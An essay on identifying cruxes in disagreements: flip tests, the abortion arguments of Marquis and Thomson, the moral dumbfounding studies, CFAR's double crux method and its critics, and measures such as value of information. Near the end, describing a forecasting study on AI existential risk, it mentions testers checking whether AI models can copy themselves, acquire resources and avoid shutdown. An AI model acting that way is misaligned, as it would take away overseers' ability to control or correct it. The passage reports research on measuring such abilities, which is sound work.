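Critics have attacked the claim that a fetus can lose such a future. Michael Tooley held that nothing has a right to life unless it can desire to go on existing, and Paul Bassen held that an embryo cannot be a victim because it lacks sentience. Marquis replies to Bassen that killing him during a month of total unconsciousness would surely make him a victim. Taylor (2009), in *The Value of Unrealized Possibilities*, reports Peter McInerney's objection that an adult's sentience gives it a stronger relation to its future than a fetus has,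 so the future isn't truly the fetus's own. Much of this dispute is about the fetus's mind, as are many arguments about personhood, so removing the word "personhood" from the argument doesn't necessarily remove the issue.

Marquis also explicitly assumes that the permissibility of abortion depends on whether the fetus is the sort of being whose life it is seriously wrong to end. Thomson attacks this step. Her violinist has a valuable future too. Marquis suggests that abortion is justified only if the loss from not aborting would be at least as great as the loss to the fetus, and nine months in bed is a smaller loss than death. By that standard you would have to stay plugged in to the violinist, unless Marquis added some principle about the use of people's bodies. They probably disagree most about whether there is such a principle, and neither could discover this by arguing about whether the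 fetus is a person.

The results of flipping the premise for different people look like this:

| Party | Supposes that the fetus is | Does the conclusion change? |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson | A person from conception | Not where pregnancy demands a large sacrifice |
| Marquis | Not a person | No |
| Someone who opposes abortion only because persons have a right to life | Not a person | Yes |
| Someone who defends abortion only because the fetus is not a person | A person from conception | Yes, unless they come to accept the violinist argument |

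Personhood is therefore a double crux for the people in the last two rows, and there may be many of them. But it is a poor description of what the two philosophers disagree about.

### Cruxes that restate the conclusion

Some premises pass every flip test but are still useless as cruxes. The clearest example is the conclusion itself. If Amir supposes that pupils should not wear uniforms, he will stop concluding that they should. Nobody would offer the conclusion as a crux, but people can miss that a premise such as "uniforms are worth having, all things considered" only restates it.

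After discussing the violinist, Thomson considers redefining the right to life as a right not to be killed unjustly, and admits that this risks circularity. If the two sides then agreed that their dispute depends on whether abortion is unjust killing, they would be right but would have made little progress, because answering that question means deciding most of what they wanted to know about abortion. Thomson makes progress only by asking a narrower question, how a fetus could have acquired a right to the woman's body. This helps because people can think about her examples of burglars and people-seeds before deciding about abortion.

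The word "person" can cause the same trouble. Marquis imagines a reader who accepts his argument, infers that fetuses have a right to life, and therefore starts calling them persons. This reader uses the word to state the conclusion, so "the fetus is a person" can't also be a reason for it. If both sides use "person" to mean a being that it is seriously wrong to kill, they may agree that personhood is the crux and learn almost nothing. If they instead mean a self-aware being, they can at least look for evidence.

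People must be able to state and support a crux without first settling the conclusion. One check is to ask what would persuade someone undecided about the conclusion. Marquis sets a similar requirement by looking for a natural property that explains why killing is wrong. People can form a view about a fetus's likely future without having a view on abortion.

Moral premises can meet the requirement too. For example, "Nobody has a right to use another person's body without permission" also applies to kidney donation, so people can examine it there. The earlier claim that uniforms leave poorer pupils better off overall is closer to Amir's conclusion than the claim about class distinctions, but it still meets the requirement because the governors could ask the poorer pupils.

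### Other beliefs that change with the premise

Reversing one belief usually means changing others, and the result can depend on which others change. Beth says she would vote for the uniform if every family could afford it. If she imagines that parents' wages have risen, her objection disappears. If she imagines that the school is paying, she may worry about what it will cut, and vote against the uniform to save the library. Every family can afford the uniform in both cases, so the governors should say how that came about and, if there are two likely ways, run the test on each.

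A false premise can also cast doubt on its source. Suppose Amir got his beliefs about both class and intruders from a uniform supplier's brochure. If he found that the brochure was wrong about class, he might well stop trusting it about intruders and change his vote. That would be sensible, but it would not mean that the premise about class was load-bearing, because he would have lost both of his arguments. He has to hold his belief about intruders fixed to test whether the premise about class is load-bearing, but let it change to predict what he would do if he really learned that the premise was false.

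Thought experiments can also change several things at once. Thomson's violinist differs from a fetus in that he is a stranger and you were kidnapped to be connected to him, and critics of the comparison can attribute the verdict to either difference. Her one-hour version is better controlled. She keeps the stranger and the kidnapping, but shortens the time and specifies that the hour won't affect your health. If your verdict changes, it must be because staying connected would be less of a burden on you.

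### When people do not accept the supposition

A person may agree to suppose something and still believe the opposite. Psychologists have argued about this for years because of an experiment in *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000). The experimenters told students at the University of Virginia about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday. The siblings use two forms of contraception, enjoy the experience, keep it secret, feel closer afterwards and decide not to do it again. Only 20% of the students said at first that this was OK.

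An interviewer then answered the students' objections. If they mentioned birth defects, for example, he reminded them of the contraception. In effect he was flipping the premise that incest does harm. By the end, the share who said it was OK had risen only to 32%. Many of the others ran out of reasons and said they just knew it was wrong. Jonathan Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, and took it as evidence that moral judgements come from quick intuitions and that people look for reasons afterwards.

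If the students had accepted that nobody would come to harm, the interviews would show that most of their conclusions did not depend on harm. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, doubted that the students had accepted this. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep the secret, 25 for the claim that sex would not damage their relationship, and 20 for the claim that it would have no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

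Next they interviewed 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. The interviewer told 19 of them that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none of the 19 changed their verdict. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, as a dumbfounded person would. Yet all 21 said they could not believe that there would be no bad consequences. When Royzman and colleagues pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, most explained that they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

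The interviewer's emphasis on harm also seems to have discouraged students from giving other reasons. Ten had said that incest broke a moral rule, which would be a reason to condemn it even if it were harmless. Seven of these ten still went on to say they were dumbfounded.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who really had no reason to disapprove. Of 53 students, 14 accepted that the siblings' act was harmless and also thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 still disapproved. When interviewers went over their answers with them, one changed her verdict and another changed her principle. A third explained that he had been describing other people's norms, so only one of the 53 students still counted as dumbfounded.

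McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, object that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that a judgement is based on it. A man who turns down a swim because it's too much effort may agree when his friend adds that the beach will be crowded, even though the crowd wasn't why he declined. They found evidence of this in their largest study, of 502 participants. Of the 125 who saw nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did, 66 had endorsed one of the beliefs that were supposed to explain why people disapprove.

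They therefore tried a stricter rule for crediting people with a reason. Participants had to mention the reason unprompted as well as endorse it and, if the reason was harm, apply it consistently to activities such as boxing and contact sports. The choice of rule makes a large difference:

| How McHugh and colleagues counted | Eligible participants | Dumbfounded | Share of eligible | Share of all 502 |
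|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 502 | 88 | 18% | 18% |
| Leaving out anyone who endorsed a reason | 84 | 9 | 11% | 2% |
| Leaving out only those who met the stricter rule | 345 | 69 | 20% | 14% |

The 2% figure is almost the same as the one student in 53, so much of the disagreement is about whom to count. The stricter rule probably credits too few people with reasons. Someone can consistently accept the risk of a broken nose in boxing but not the risk of a ruined family, and McHugh and colleagues allow that people may hold narrower principles about harm. They have a better point about the interviews that reduced four dumbfounded students to one. Pointing out an inconsistency pressures people to remove it, though it also lets them correct a careless answer.

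Later studies keep finding a minority who say they have no reason. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017) reports rates of 17% in interviews and 16% to 20% in computer tasks. In *Just wrong?* (2023), McHugh, Zhang and colleagues from the same research group put the story of Julie and Mark to people outside the West. "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" was the answer chosen by 7 of 42 people in China and 33 of 181 in India. In India, 47 people gave this answer about pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. It is hard to believe that they had no reason, since the man dies. They may instead have been unable to say why his death mattered more than the other five deaths.

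Some people probably do keep a moral verdict after losing every reason they can find for it, but far fewer than the original interviews suggested. Most of the others who seemed to do so never accepted the changed premise. Anyone running a flip test should therefore ask separately whether the person could believe the supposition. If they couldn't, their unchanged verdict doesn't show that they would hold it without the premise. The same applies to the death penalty supporters who told Gallup that they would keep their view even if new evidence disproved deterrence, because some of them may have gone on believing in deterrence while they answered.

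## Double crux: two people look for a premise they share

A flip test shows what one person's conclusion depends on. In double crux, two people run flip tests together, looking for a premise they disagree about where either person would change their conclusion if they changed their mind about the premise. If they find one, they can investigate it instead of debating the conclusion.

### The method

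CFAR published the method in 2016 with four prerequisites. Each person must be able to think, "I might be the one who's wrong here." They should assume the other person is acting in good faith and be curious about what that person believes. They also need to believe that almost every well-defined question has a true answer, even if nobody could ever find it. CFAR's examples of such questions include how many grasshoppers are alive right now and whether orange is superior to green.

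That last requirement may put off people who doubt that moral questions have true answers, and the example of orange won't persuade them. But the method doesn't need it. If two people come to agree about the premise, and each adjusts their conclusion as they said they would, they will agree about the conclusion too, whether or not the question has a true answer.

The method itself has five steps:

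1. Find a disagreement. A difference in confidence will do, as when one person thinks something 60% likely and the other 90%.
2. Operationalize it, which means restating it in terms specific enough to check. Instead of discussing whether you should be more outgoing, discuss whether you should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday morning.
3. Seek double cruxes. Each person lists their own cruxes separately and then compares lists with the other. They also search together, by saying what it would take to make them stop believing something.
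4. Resonate. Each person spends time imagining that the premise is true and then that it is false, and watches for any unspoken doubt that their conclusion would really change.
5. Repeat, looking for a crux of the crux, until they reach something they can look up or test.

The fourth step guards against the problem in the Julie and Mark interviews, where people went along with a supposition they didn't believe.

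CFAR also describes a weak version for when only one of the two people has heard of double crux. It warns that if the other person is already angry, proposing to discuss the underlying reasons for their beliefs will sound like a trap.

Eli Tyre, who has taught double crux more than anyone else at CFAR, doesn't recommend following the five steps in order. In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, he reports that double cruxes mostly turn up when one person makes a point and the other checks whether it is a crux for them too. His *The Basic Double Crux pattern* reduces the method to four moves by a facilitator, with a deliberately silly example. Barbra thinks nobody should drink tea, because it causes cancer, while Alex loves tea. The facilitator repeats Barbra's view to make sure he has understood, then asks whether she would be fine with tea if it didn't cause cancer.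 She says yes. He asks Alex whether tea causes cancer, and Alex says no. Finally, he asks whether Alex would change sides if it did, and Alex says yes. They write down the double crux and look for another one underneath it.

In real conversations, each of the four moves can take fifteen minutes, mostly because people explain their point at length and the facilitator has to find a one-sentence summary they will accept. Tyre likes to set aside at least four hours.

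### Why settling the premise ends the dispute

Barbra has said that tea would be fine if it didn't cause cancer. Alex has said that it wouldn't be fine if it did. Each has described what they would do if they turned out to be wrong about cancer, and only one of them can be wrong:

| | Barbra | Alex |
|---|---|---|
| Tea causes cancer | Still against tea | Turns against tea |
| Tea does not cause cancer | Accepts tea | Still in favour of tea |

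So they end up agreeing whatever the evidence shows. If cancer had been a crux only for Barbra, evidence that tea doesn't cause cancer would have ended the dispute, but Alex would have kept drinking tea even if the evidence showed that it does.

This works only if both of them accept the evidence about cancer, nothing else relevant changes in the meantime, and each has predicted their own reaction correctly. Sabien acknowledges in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, that one person's conclusion may not change even after the two have checked the premise definitively. The risk grows with each if-then statement they add to the chain. If each statement has a 0.9 chance of holding up, a chain of three has only a 0.9³, or about 0.73, chance.

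CFAR's post makes a stronger claim, that finding the premise is already a victory because the two people now share a belief about "the causal nature of the universe". If B is their premise and A is the conclusion, they supposedly agree that A is true if B is true, and false if B is false. But the flip tests got only one of these statements from each person. With C for "tea causes cancer" and S for "people should stop drinking tea", the answers were:

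- Barbra: if not C, then not S.
- Alex: if C, then S.

Barbra would presumably agree with Alex's statement too, since she already believes both halves of it, but she may have a different reason. Perhaps she thinks people should avoid anything that raises their risk of cancer, while Alex thinks that pleasure can justify some risk, though not the pleasure of tea. They will agree about tea whatever the evidence shows, but they will still disagree about bacon. To reach the kind of shared model CFAR has in mind, they would also have to compare their reasons for the if-then statements.

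### Lewis's objections

Gregory Lewis, who had worked in public health, argued in 2017 that double crux suits disagreements in which both people's views depend on a single premise, and that reasonable people seldom disagree this way. His own views on whether God exists, or whether the UK's top rate of income tax should be higher, come from weighing many considerations. If someone convinced him that suffering was no evidence against God, he would still be fairly sceptical. If he convinced a believer that it was strong evidence, the believer might well still believe on other grounds.

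Double cruxes should be rarer still, because both people need a crux and it has to be the same one. If each person had a single crux in 30% of disagreements, independently of the other, both would have one in only 9%, and some of those pairs wouldn't match. This estimate is probably too low, since people who argue with each other tend to respond to the same points.

Cruxes can also be one-sided. Lewis had a bet with Carl Shulman about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, was doing good research. Lewis expected to change his mind substantially if he lost. But he saw no reason why Shulman should change his if Shulman lost, since Shulman might have other reasons for a favourable view.

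People may also agree about which side a consideration favours but disagree about how strongly. A convinced atheist and a doubter who leans slightly towards belief can both count suffering as evidence against God, though only the atheist finds it overwhelming. CFAR allows for differences in confidence, so the two could look for a crux for the claim that atheism is "almost certain". Lewis replies that words like "almost certain" are too vague for this. And if any change in credence counts as changing your mind, every consideration becomes a crux.

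He suspects that people trained in double crux often call strong considerations cruxes, and he offers a way to check. If you would definitely give up a conclusion if you stopped believing a premise, your credence in the conclusion can't be higher than your credence in the premise. Suppose someone says that their crux for opposing a tax rise is that it would cause a recession. They have a credence of 0.9 that the rise is bad, but only 0.6 that it would cause a recession. They say the rise isn't bad if it doesn't cause a recession, and they give that a 0.4 chance, so their credence that it is bad should be at most 0.6.

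A more lenient definition of a crux requires only that the person would change sides if the premise were false. Here, that means their credence in the conclusion would fall below 0.5 without a recession. Since they put the chance of a recession at 0.6, their overall credence could be at most 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Their stated credence is higher, so either the recession isn't their crux or they need to revise their numbers. Lewis predicted that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by CFAR's graduates would break the strict rule, and offered to bet on it.

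His most worrying objection is that a crux may be a symptom of bad reasoning. If experts base their view of a question on a dozen considerations and you base yours on one, you have probably given that one too much weight. Two people who share this mistake may find a double crux, settle it correctly, agree on the conclusion and become more confident in it without noticing the other eleven considerations.

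### Eight reasons, any five of which are enough

CFAR's example of a person with eight co-cruxes shows what we miss by flipping one premise at a time. Suppose Priya has eight reasons for moving to Leeds, any five of which would be enough to make her go. Her husband Tom wants to stay.

If Tom asks about the reasons one at a time, Priya will truthfully answer that losing that reason wouldn't change her mind, because she would still have seven. None of the 28 pairs would change it either, nor any of the 56 groups of three. But any group of four would, because it would leave her with only four reasons. In the language of argument maps, she has 56 minimal support sets of five reasons each, and no reason belongs to all of them. (CFAR's wording could also mean that she would change her mind on losing any five, in which case Tom would need one more.)

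Now suppose that Tom refutes one reason each evening. She doesn't change her mind on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. On Thursday he shows that the house prices are worse than she thought, and she gives up on Leeds. By Wednesday night each of her five remaining reasons was a crux, though none had been on Monday morning. Refuting any one of the five would have changed her mind, even though both of them would naturally say afterwards that the decision had depended on house prices. Whether a premise is a crux can depend on what the person has already conceded.

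They could combine the reasons into a single premise, such as "we'd have a better life in Leeds", but that comes close to restating the conclusion. Tom would do better to ask how many of the eight reasons she would have to lose before changing her mind. CFAR advises people in this position to say so and carry on in whatever way seems best, which is sensible but leaves them to work out how.

### Ranking considerations instead

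Lewis thinks that good philosophers already have a better procedure. When two people notice that their credences differ, each offers the considerations that influence them most. They rank these by how sensitive their credence is to each one, also weighing how much they disagree about it and how likely either of them is to change their view of it. Then they discuss the considerations in order, moving on when the next looks more promising. Neither person has to find a premise that would change anyone's mind by itself, and their top considerations can differ.

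Following the procedure can mean setting aside a double crux. A utilitarian judges actions by how much good they do, while a deontologist thinks some actions are wrong even if they do more good. Lewis says this difference is often a double crux for practical questions such as euthanasia. But neither person is likely to abandon a moral theory in one conversation, so they usually do better to talk about something else.

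For example, giving up utilitarianism might lower someone's credence that euthanasia should be legal by 0.6. If an afternoon's discussion has a 1 in 100 chance of persuading them to do so, the expected change is 0.006. Becoming convinced that legal euthanasia puts pressure on frail people might lower their credence by only 0.2, but if the discussion has a 1 in 5 chance of convincing them, the expected change is 0.04, nearly seven times as large.

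People can also use the procedure to decide when to stop. Lewis thinks that if one of them has never heard of an important consideration, they will often learn more by going away and reading about it.

One of CFAR's instructors put the overlap between this approach and double crux at about 85%, while Lewis put it at 25%. Tyre sometimes uses a similar method, listing all the key considerations and discussing them one at a time. He says this needs paper and a firm but gentle facilitator, because almost everyone tries to hop between topics until they feel sure their other concerns won't get lost.

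The evidence for Lewis's procedure is no better than the evidence for double crux. He recommends it because he has watched exceptionally able philosophers use it, but they might disagree productively with any procedure. Unlike double crux, however, it handles Priya's eight reasons.

### Tyre's reply

Tyre accepted much of this. He agreed that cruxes are often one-sided, and said that single cruxes are still useful. But he thought that Lewis was wrong about how rare they are, and that a belief can have a crux even when someone has many reasons for it.

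Tyre's example is his belief that objects fall with an acceleration of about 9.8 metres per second squared. He has many reasons for it, including textbooks, school experiments and his general trust in science. If he found out that he was on the moon, none of them would matter any more. The textbooks would still be right about Earth, but his reasons supported his conclusion only on the premise that he was on Earth. Tyre suspects that many stubborn disagreements are like this. Each person has plenty of evidence, but they differ about a background assumption that determines which evidence is relevant, and neither mentions it because both take it for granted.

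He also describes signs to look out for. One is that the other person cheerfully concedes arguments you thought were decisive. In a partly fictionalised case, someone agrees with everything you say about the damage from global warming but doesn't care about cutting emissions, because they expect things to get so bad that only geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) will help. Another sign is surprise. Two people were arguing about open borders when one discovered that the other expected immigration to stay at about its present level if the borders opened. That was a double crux, and they resolved it with published statistics and a rough estimate.

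The moon example shows that a belief with many supports can have a crux, but it doesn't show that this is common. Tyre uses probability to argue that it is. If Alice and Bob's views on open borders really did depend on 50 separate factors, it would be a strange coincidence for most of them to point one way for Alice and the other way for Bob. If the factors were like coin tosses, the chance that at least 35 would favour open borders for Alice and at least 35 would oppose them for Bob is about 1 in 90,000. Since people do have such lopsided lists, the factors must be correlated, and Tyre concludes that some underlying belief, the crux, generates the differences.

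The factors are surely correlated, as he says, but their common source needn't be a premise that anyone could check. It might be loyalty to a party, or the conclusion itself, as it seems to have been for the Californians who endorsed every reason on their own side of the death penalty debate. A commenter on *The Basic Double Crux pattern* makes the related point that if you came to believe a premise because you already believed the conclusion, learning that the premise is false may shake you, but it won't remove whatever first convinced you of the conclusion.

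The two men may disagree partly because they have different kinds of dispute in mind. Lewis is thinking of God, taxes and the quality of research programmes. Tyre says double crux works best for two people who have strong gut feelings about a practical decision they have to make together. People in that position often have similar goals, and they may have formed their opinions quickly, without weighing many considerations, which would make a single crux more likely. This description fits a couple arguing about Leeds, or two school governors about to vote, better than two philosophers of religion.

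Tyre is also more optimistic than most people about disputes over values. He says that these disputes rarely come down to a fundamental difference, and that people can often treat a value like a belief, because some possible observation would persuade them to adopt or drop it.

### Evidence that it works

CFAR has figures from workshops where participants took a class on double crux, then paired off, chose something they disagreed about and tried the method for about 20 minutes, with staff available to help. Of 124 people, 49% said they had found a double crux. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated the value of the conversation 7.8 on average. The average was 8.1 among those who had found a double crux and 7.6 among those who hadn't.

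The 49% is higher than Lewis's argument would suggest. One of CFAR's instructors had said that he would value the method highly if people could find double cruxes in 40% to 70% of disagreements, and would lean towards dropping it at 10% to 25%. But the participants picked their own topics, and nobody checked whether they had found a double crux or just a strong consideration. The ratings are also hard to interpret without a comparison group. Participants might enjoy 20 minutes of almost any structured conversation with interesting strangers, especially if they have paid a lot to attend.

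It is unclear whether double crux adds anything to the habits it presupposes. Lewis thinks that people who are humble, curious and willing to change their minds will disagree just as well without it. In an informal comparison at one CFAR workshop, half the group learned double crux in the usual way, while the other half discussed what makes conversations go badly or well. The double crux group later did noticeably better at resolving disagreements, though the instructor who reported this gave no numbers. The instructor also noted that nobody had told the other group to restate their disagreements as specific predictions or observations, which might explain the result. This could account for most of the difference, since Tyre attributes about 60% of the method's power to being specific and says that around half of disagreements disappear at that step.

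Reports from elsewhere are mixed. According to a comment on the LessWrong copy of CFAR's original post, *Double Crux*, a group in Chicago tried the technique in pairs at blackboards "with moderate success". The pairs spent about 15 minutes on their first double crux, and then the conversations mostly broke down. One person came to accept every factual premise that their doubts about cryonics had seemed to depend on, but still had doubts. *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* notes that the technique hadn't spread beyond circles close to CFAR, perhaps because it is hard to learn without being shown.

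CFAR's handbook says that double crux "has yet to receive formal study". *Testing the Efficacy of Disagreement Resolution Techniques* proposes a randomised trial that would test it. Participants would give their credences for the possible answers to multiple-choice questions, and the experimenter would pair people who disagreed. Some pairs would get no advice, some would get general advice about treating each other as partners and asking lots of questions, and some would take a short online course in double crux. After talking for at least half an hour, everyone would give their credences again and be paid according to their accuracy.

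The important comparison is with the pairs given general advice, because they would have been told to adopt many of the good habits that Lewis credits. The proposal is to measure how far each pair's credences converged and, separately, how far each person moved towards the right answer, since a pair can agree on something false. Someone whose credence in the right answer rose from 0.2 to 0.5, for example, would have gone from odds of 1:4 to 1:1, a fourfold improvement, or two bits of evidence.

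With 30 people in each group, the planned pilot could have detected only a fairly large benefit. According to the proposal, if individual results had a standard deviation of two bits, the groups would have to differ by about 0.85 bits to reach significance at the 5% level. Its author promised to publish the data whatever they showed, but neither those results nor any other controlled test seems to have appeared. The case for double crux therefore rests on reports from people who teach and use it.

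Even a successful trial of this kind would not show whether double crux works for moral disputes, because the trial needs questions with known right answers. An experimenter could measure whether two people who argued about abortion ended up closer to agreement, but would have no answer key to score their answers against.

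## Measuring how far a premise moves a belief

When Tom refuted Priya's first three reasons for moving to Leeds, a flip test would have shown no change, because she still wanted to go. But she was presumably less sure by then, and Tom could have seen that he was making progress by measuring how much less sure she was. Value of information (VOI) is how much one person can expect to learn about a conclusion by finding out whether a premise is true. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much closer two people can expect their views on the conclusion to get if they both find out.

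### Value of information

VOI relies on a measure of uncertainty called entropy. For someone with a credence of p in a conclusion, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Here log₂ p is the power to which 2 must be raised to give p, so log₂ ¼ is −2. Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when p is 0.5, and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. Amir's credence of 0.8 that pupils should wear uniforms has an entropy of 0.72 bits.

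VOI is a person's present entropy minus the entropy they can expect to have once they know whether the premise is true:

VOI = H(p) − q H(p₁) − (1 − q) H(p₀).

- p is their present credence in the conclusion.
- q is their credence in the premise.
- p₁ is the credence they would have in the conclusion if they learned that the premise was true.
- p₀ is the credence they would have in the conclusion if they learned that it was false.

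Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *CruxBench*, which scores questions written by language models. They note that the formula equals the mutual information between premise and conclusion. Mutual information is symmetric, so learning the truth about the conclusion would tell you exactly as much about the premise as learning the truth about the premise would tell you about the conclusion.

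The four numbers must satisfy p = q p₁ + (1 − q) p₀. The LessWrong essay *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* uses this equation to improve a forecast. Its author estimates q, p₁ and p₀ for one crux, then calculates a new credence of 13% in the conclusion.

Amir has a credence of 0.8 that uniforms reduce class distinctions. If he learned that they don't, his credence in the conclusion would drop from 0.8 to 0.2, so it must rise to 0.95 if he learns that they do. The VOI of this premise is 0.722 − 0.8 × 0.286 − 0.2 × 0.722, or about 0.35 bits, nearly half of his uncertainty. The premise about bullying, which would move his credence only to 0.6 or 0.85, has a VOI of 0.04 bits.

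The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make better predictions, has applied VOI to a real dispute, about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. In its report on the project, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of someone whose credence in a catastrophe is 25%. This person thinks that a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their credence will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. The entropies are:

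| Situation | Credence in catastrophe | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 0.811 bits |
| The event happens | 6.2% | 0.335 bits |
| The event doesn't happen | 29.7% | 0.878 bits |

The VOI is 0.811 − 0.2 × 0.335 − 0.8 × 0.878, or about 0.042 bits. The answer will leave this person slightly less certain in 80% of cases, but in the other 20% it reduces their uncertainty by enough to lower the average.

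Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.811 bits, so the event is worth about 5% of the maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues mostly report such percentages, which allow comparisons between people who start with very different amounts of uncertainty. (Their raw VOI figures use base-10 logarithms, so they are about 3.3 times smaller than figures in bits, but the percentages are the same.) They chose this example to match the best question they found for a typical worried participant. The event is about as informative as bullying is to Amir, who would vote for uniforms whatever he learned about bullying.

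### Where VOI and flip tests disagree

A flip test is better than value of information (VOI) at showing what a belief rests on, but it ignores how likely the premise is to be false, so VOI is the better guide to what is worth investigating. Amir would turn against uniforms if they ate pupils, but he is so sure they don't that checking has almost no VOI. Rosenberg and colleagues use the term "red flags" for unlikely events like this that would greatly raise someone's estimate of a risk. For example, sceptics about AI risk said that two AI-caused disasters by 2030, with the later one much larger, would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%. But they gave those disasters only about a 0.25% chance, so the VOI was around 0.01% of the maximum.

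VOI also doesn't depend on the credence at which a decision changes. Suppose a governor has a credence of 0.51 in favour of uniforms, which would become 0.53 or 0.49 depending on whether a premise is true. If the premise is as likely to be true as false, its VOI is about 0.001 bits, even though it determines whether the governor votes for uniforms.

Nor is VOI the only reasonable measure. Dai and colleagues point out that others can rank the same questions differently. One alternative, called impact, is the average size of the change in credence. Take someone with a credence of 0.1 in a conclusion and two questions they could ask:

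| | Chance of a yes | Credence after yes | Credence after no | Impact | VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.021 bits |
| Question B | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.075 | 0.048 | 0.065 bits |

A scores slightly higher than B on impact, but B scores three times as high as A on VOI. B has a small chance of moving this person from doubting the conclusion to thinking it likely, which raises VOI more than many small adjustments would.

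### Value of discrimination

A premise can be informative to both parties without bringing them closer to agreement. Suppose Amir's credence in favour of uniforms is 0.8 and Beth's is 0.2, and both have a credence of 0.5 that uniforms improve attendance. If they learn that uniforms do improve attendance, Amir will go up to 0.9 and Beth to 0.3. If they learn that uniforms don't, Amir will drop to 0.7 and Beth to 0.1. Learning the answer reduces each person's uncertainty about the conclusion by 0.047 bits on average, but their credences will still differ by 0.6 either way.

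VOD measures the change in the gap. Write a and b for their credences in the conclusion, with the same subscripts as before. In its simplest form,

VOD = |a − b| − q |a₁ − b₁| − (1 − q) |a₀ − b₀|.

The two people may give the premise different probabilities, so q is now a compromise between those probabilities. They can expect to end up closer together if the VOD is positive and further apart if it is negative.

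If Amir will have the higher credence whatever the answer, and q_A and q_B are his and Beth's credences in the premise, the formula rearranges to

VOD = (q_A − q)(a₁ − a₀) + (q − q_B)(b₁ − b₀).

Each half multiplies two numbers, which match the two conditions for a crux. The first is how far one person's credence in the premise lies from the compromise, which reflects how contested the premise is. The second is how much the premise matters to that person, which reflects how load-bearing it is. Both halves are therefore zero if the two people agree about the premise, as they do about attendance, or if it matters to neither of them.

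The premise about class does better. Amir gives it a probability of 0.8 and Beth gives it 0.2, so the compromise is 0.5. Amir's credence in the conclusion will rise to 0.95 if the premise turns out to be true and fall to 0.2 if it turns out to be false, while Beth's will stay at 0.2 either way. The gap between them will therefore be either 0.75 or zero. Weighted by the compromise probability, the expected gap is 0.375, down from 0.6.

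Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic version, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. In place of |a − b| they add up what each person would gain in forecasting score by adopting the other's credence, if the other were right. This comes to

(a − b) × (log a/(1 − a) − log b/(1 − b)).

To get q, they convert the two probabilities to odds, multiply them and take the square root. On this scale, the answer about attendance would increase Amir and Beth's disagreement by about 10%, because one of them would have moved closer to certainty.

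### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The institute ran its project in April and May 2023 and published the report in 2024 and a journal version in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments), and the other two were experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. In the project, an existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

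Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on an online forum and had one-to-one video calls in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the most promising into questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants estimated how likely the event in each question was, and how likely they would think a catastrophe was if that event happened. The researchers calculated how likely participants would think a catastrophe was if the event didn't happen.

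The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had reacted to recent AI progress, so even this modest convergence was partly due to the news. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other side did.

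*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had done joint research with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants whom they call Blake and Yael:

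| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Credence in catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

According to the report, the answer should cut the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by 5.35%, a percentage calculated on the logarithmic scale. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7, so Blake and Yael can expect to get roughly one point closer.

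Even this point depends on using a compromise probability. By Yael's own estimates, the expected gap doesn't shrink at all, because Blake will hardly move and nobody can consistently expect their own credence to fall. Blake, who thinks the alarming result less likely, expects Yael's credence to fall by about 1.8 points. People who look for a crux with a high VOD are often looking for a test that each expects to move the other's credence toward their own.

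### Which questions mattered to whom

The table below gives the median results for some of the questions. All but the last concern events by 2030. The final column shows the expected change in the logarithmic measure of disagreement for the median pair of opponents.

| Question | Probability (concerned / sceptics) | Share of maximum VOI (concerned / sceptics) | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
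| Testers find that AI can copy itself, get resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 1.35% / 0.90% | 5.4% less |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 2.43% / 0% | 10.3% more |
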